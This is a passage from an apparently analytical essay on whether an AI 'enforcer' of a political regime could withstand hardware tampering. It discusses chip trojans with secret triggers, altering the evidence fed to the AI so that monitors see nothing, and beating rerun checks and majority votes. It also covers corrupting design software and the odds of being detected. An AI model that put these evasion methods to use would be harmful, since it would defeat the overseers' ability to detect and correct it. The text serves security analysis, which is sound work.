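Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties face a similar problem, because a government may have to rely on chips that a rival designed or operates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, says that using chips' built-in security features for verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". One expert said that researchers had broken the protections of every hardware security module they had got hold of. Flaws in silicon are also expensive to fix. Replacing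 four million of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. They are more hopeful about verification as a whole, because physical inspections can often make up for immature technology. A regime checking its own hardware would have an advantage over treaty inspectors, who have to protect the other side's secrets, because it can open any chip it owns.

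*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests speeding up chip inspection by taking many copies of a chip, stripping each down to a different layer and scanning them all at the same time. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so one complete picture could use up 100 accelerators, worth $3 million at the H100's price. That is affordable, but the method works only if the copies are identical. If one of the 100 contained a trojan, the inspectors would see only one layer of that chip.

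The study also recommends whistleblower programs and interviews by inspectors, which are more likely to expose a plot if it has many accomplices or disloyal ones. If each accomplice had a 2% chance per year of exposing the plot, twenty people would have less than a 2% chance of keeping it secret for ten years, while two people would have a 67% chance. An attack that needs only one or two people, such as swapping a few look-alike cells in a layout file, is therefore especially dangerous.

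### Steering decisions instead of causing faults

The best reason to think an enforcer could withstand hardware tampering is still that no published experiment has used hardware to give a large model a lasting new policy. If an enforcer kept learning, its weights would keep changing, so replacement weights that an attacker had prepared for one version might not work in the next. But resetting the enforcer often, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, would remove this protection by restoring the same weights each time.

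An attacker who controlled the host machine might do better to change the evidence in a case before the enforcer read it than to alter the enforcer's weights. Stuxnet did something similar at Natanz, where it fed false readings to the controllers. The enforcer would then reason correctly from false evidence, so overseers who examined its internal computations would find no sign of disloyalty. They could still catch the change by comparing the evidence with a copy stored elsewhere.

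Simulated tests might not expose the tampering either. Finnveden and colleagues worry about an AI that misbehaves only when it sees something its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. They suggest supervising the AI whenever such an input appears. A trojan with a secret trigger creates the same problem, but its trigger could be a phrase in an ordinary-looking case file, and then nobody would know when to supervise.

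### Comparison with other copies

Suppose the overseers rerun a random 1% of rulings on unrelated hardware and always recognize an altered result. If an attacker changes *m* rulings, the chance that none of them gets rechecked is

0.99ᵐ.

If overseers rerun a random 1% of rulings, an attacker who alters one ruling has a 99% chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to 37% for 100 altered rulings and to under 1% for 500. An attacker could therefore probably get away with changing one important ruling, such as who should lead the regime, but not with favoring one faction in hundreds of cases. Overseers could reduce the risk by rerunning every important ruling.

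In practice, an altered result may be hard to recognize. Finnveden and colleagues want the voting copies to have slightly different experiences, so that random drift in one doesn't affect the rest. Untampered copies would then sometimes disagree, and a trojan's effect might look like ordinary disagreement.

An attacker would do best if every copy of the AI ran on the same altered chip design. The copies would then agree with one another, and the altered ruling would win a vote among them. Reloading the original AI wouldn't help if its weights changed on their way into the chip, as in *Evil from Within*. For a comparison between copies to be useful, the overseers would need to run some of them on machines that didn't share the suspect design.

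### One altered server in 100,000

Consider an enforcer with 10,000 servers, each replaced every five years. Over 50 years, its operators would install 100,000 servers. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of containing hidden tampering, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

One compromised server may not have much influence. If the operators divided the work evenly, it would handle one case in 10,000 for at most five years, and when a case went to several machines, the others could outvote it. It would be much more dangerous if it counted the votes, kept the reference copy of the weights or held a signing key. The operators could make the servers with these roles harder to target by choosing them at random after delivery.

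A trojan in a shared design would affect far more machines. Suppose the operators use one design at a time and replace it every five years, and each design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a trojan. These chances are invented, like the one-in-a-million figure, but they show why the attacker's position in the supply chain matters:

| | Tampering with individual servers | Trojan in a shared design |
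|---|---|---|
| Number over 50 years | 100,000 servers | 10 designs |
| Chance that each is altered | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Servers affected by one success | 1 | 10,000 |
| Average number of altered servers | 0.1 | 100 |

A successful attack on the design is less likely in this example, but the average number of altered servers is 1,000 times higher. Only a design attack would give an attacker a majority of the machines. An enforcer's operators would therefore do better to spend most of their inspection budget on checking designs and sampling each new production run than on watching individual repairs.

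### An enforcer that makes its own chips

A sufficiently powerful enforcer could run its own factories and inspections, which would remove human suppliers from later generations of hardware. However, it would start with chips and design software that people had made, and it would use both to design and check its next chips.

Someone who tampered with those first machines would want the change to carry over to their successors, like the hidden code in Thompson's compiler. This would be hard to do with a trojan in silicon. Corrupted design software is a more plausible threat because it processes every new design. A trojan could also give its maker remote access to the first machines, which the maker could then use to corrupt the design software.

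The enforcer could adapt Wheeler's method by designing each chip with two unrelated sets of tools and investigating any differences in how the two versions behave. It could also inspect the chips with older computers from a different supplier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise suggests that treaty inspectors compare devices from several suppliers. This comparison works only if the suppliers haven't coordinated their backdoors.

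Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution doesn't have to be perfectly stable at first, because it can keep improving its protections. Suppose the first generation of hardware has a 1% chance of hidden corruption. If the chance stayed at 1% for ten generations, the total risk would be about 9.6%. If better checks halved the chance with each generation, the total would stay below 2%, however many generations followed. In that case, most of the danger would come at the founding, when the regime had the least experience and depended most on outsiders.

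The enforcer could also stop changing its chip design. Finnveden and colleagues mention halting technological progress as an extreme way to prevent drift. This would also help with hardware security, because inspectors could keep using the same golden chips as a reference. But attackers would also have more time to study the design, and any trojan the founders missed would be in every replacement chip.

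### Who would gain from tampering

Tampering could weaken a regime's hold on power. Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts that digital error correction could make a bad regime very stable. To disrupt such a regime, the group proposes introducing errors into the AI or its computing hardware, or making it restart regularly or gradually wear out. It acknowledges that random errors would make the AI worse at everything, including work that people depend on. It expects the errors to interrupt the regime's control only briefly, and others would have to act during that time.

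Error correction would also remove random errors if they affected only a few machines. An opponent of the regime would therefore have to disrupt many machines at once. A trojan shared by those machines could do that without steering any decisions.

Redirecting the enforcer would more likely benefit a rival government, a major supplier or a faction inside the regime, which are the most likely to have the access and expertise needed. Citizens could end up with a different ruler and the same system of surveillance. The new controller might have only about five years before the altered hardware was due for replacement, but could use that time to change the reference copy of the weights or the list of trusted suppliers. If the change reached all the stored copies, the backups and majority votes meant to protect the founders' rules would then protect the new controller's rules.
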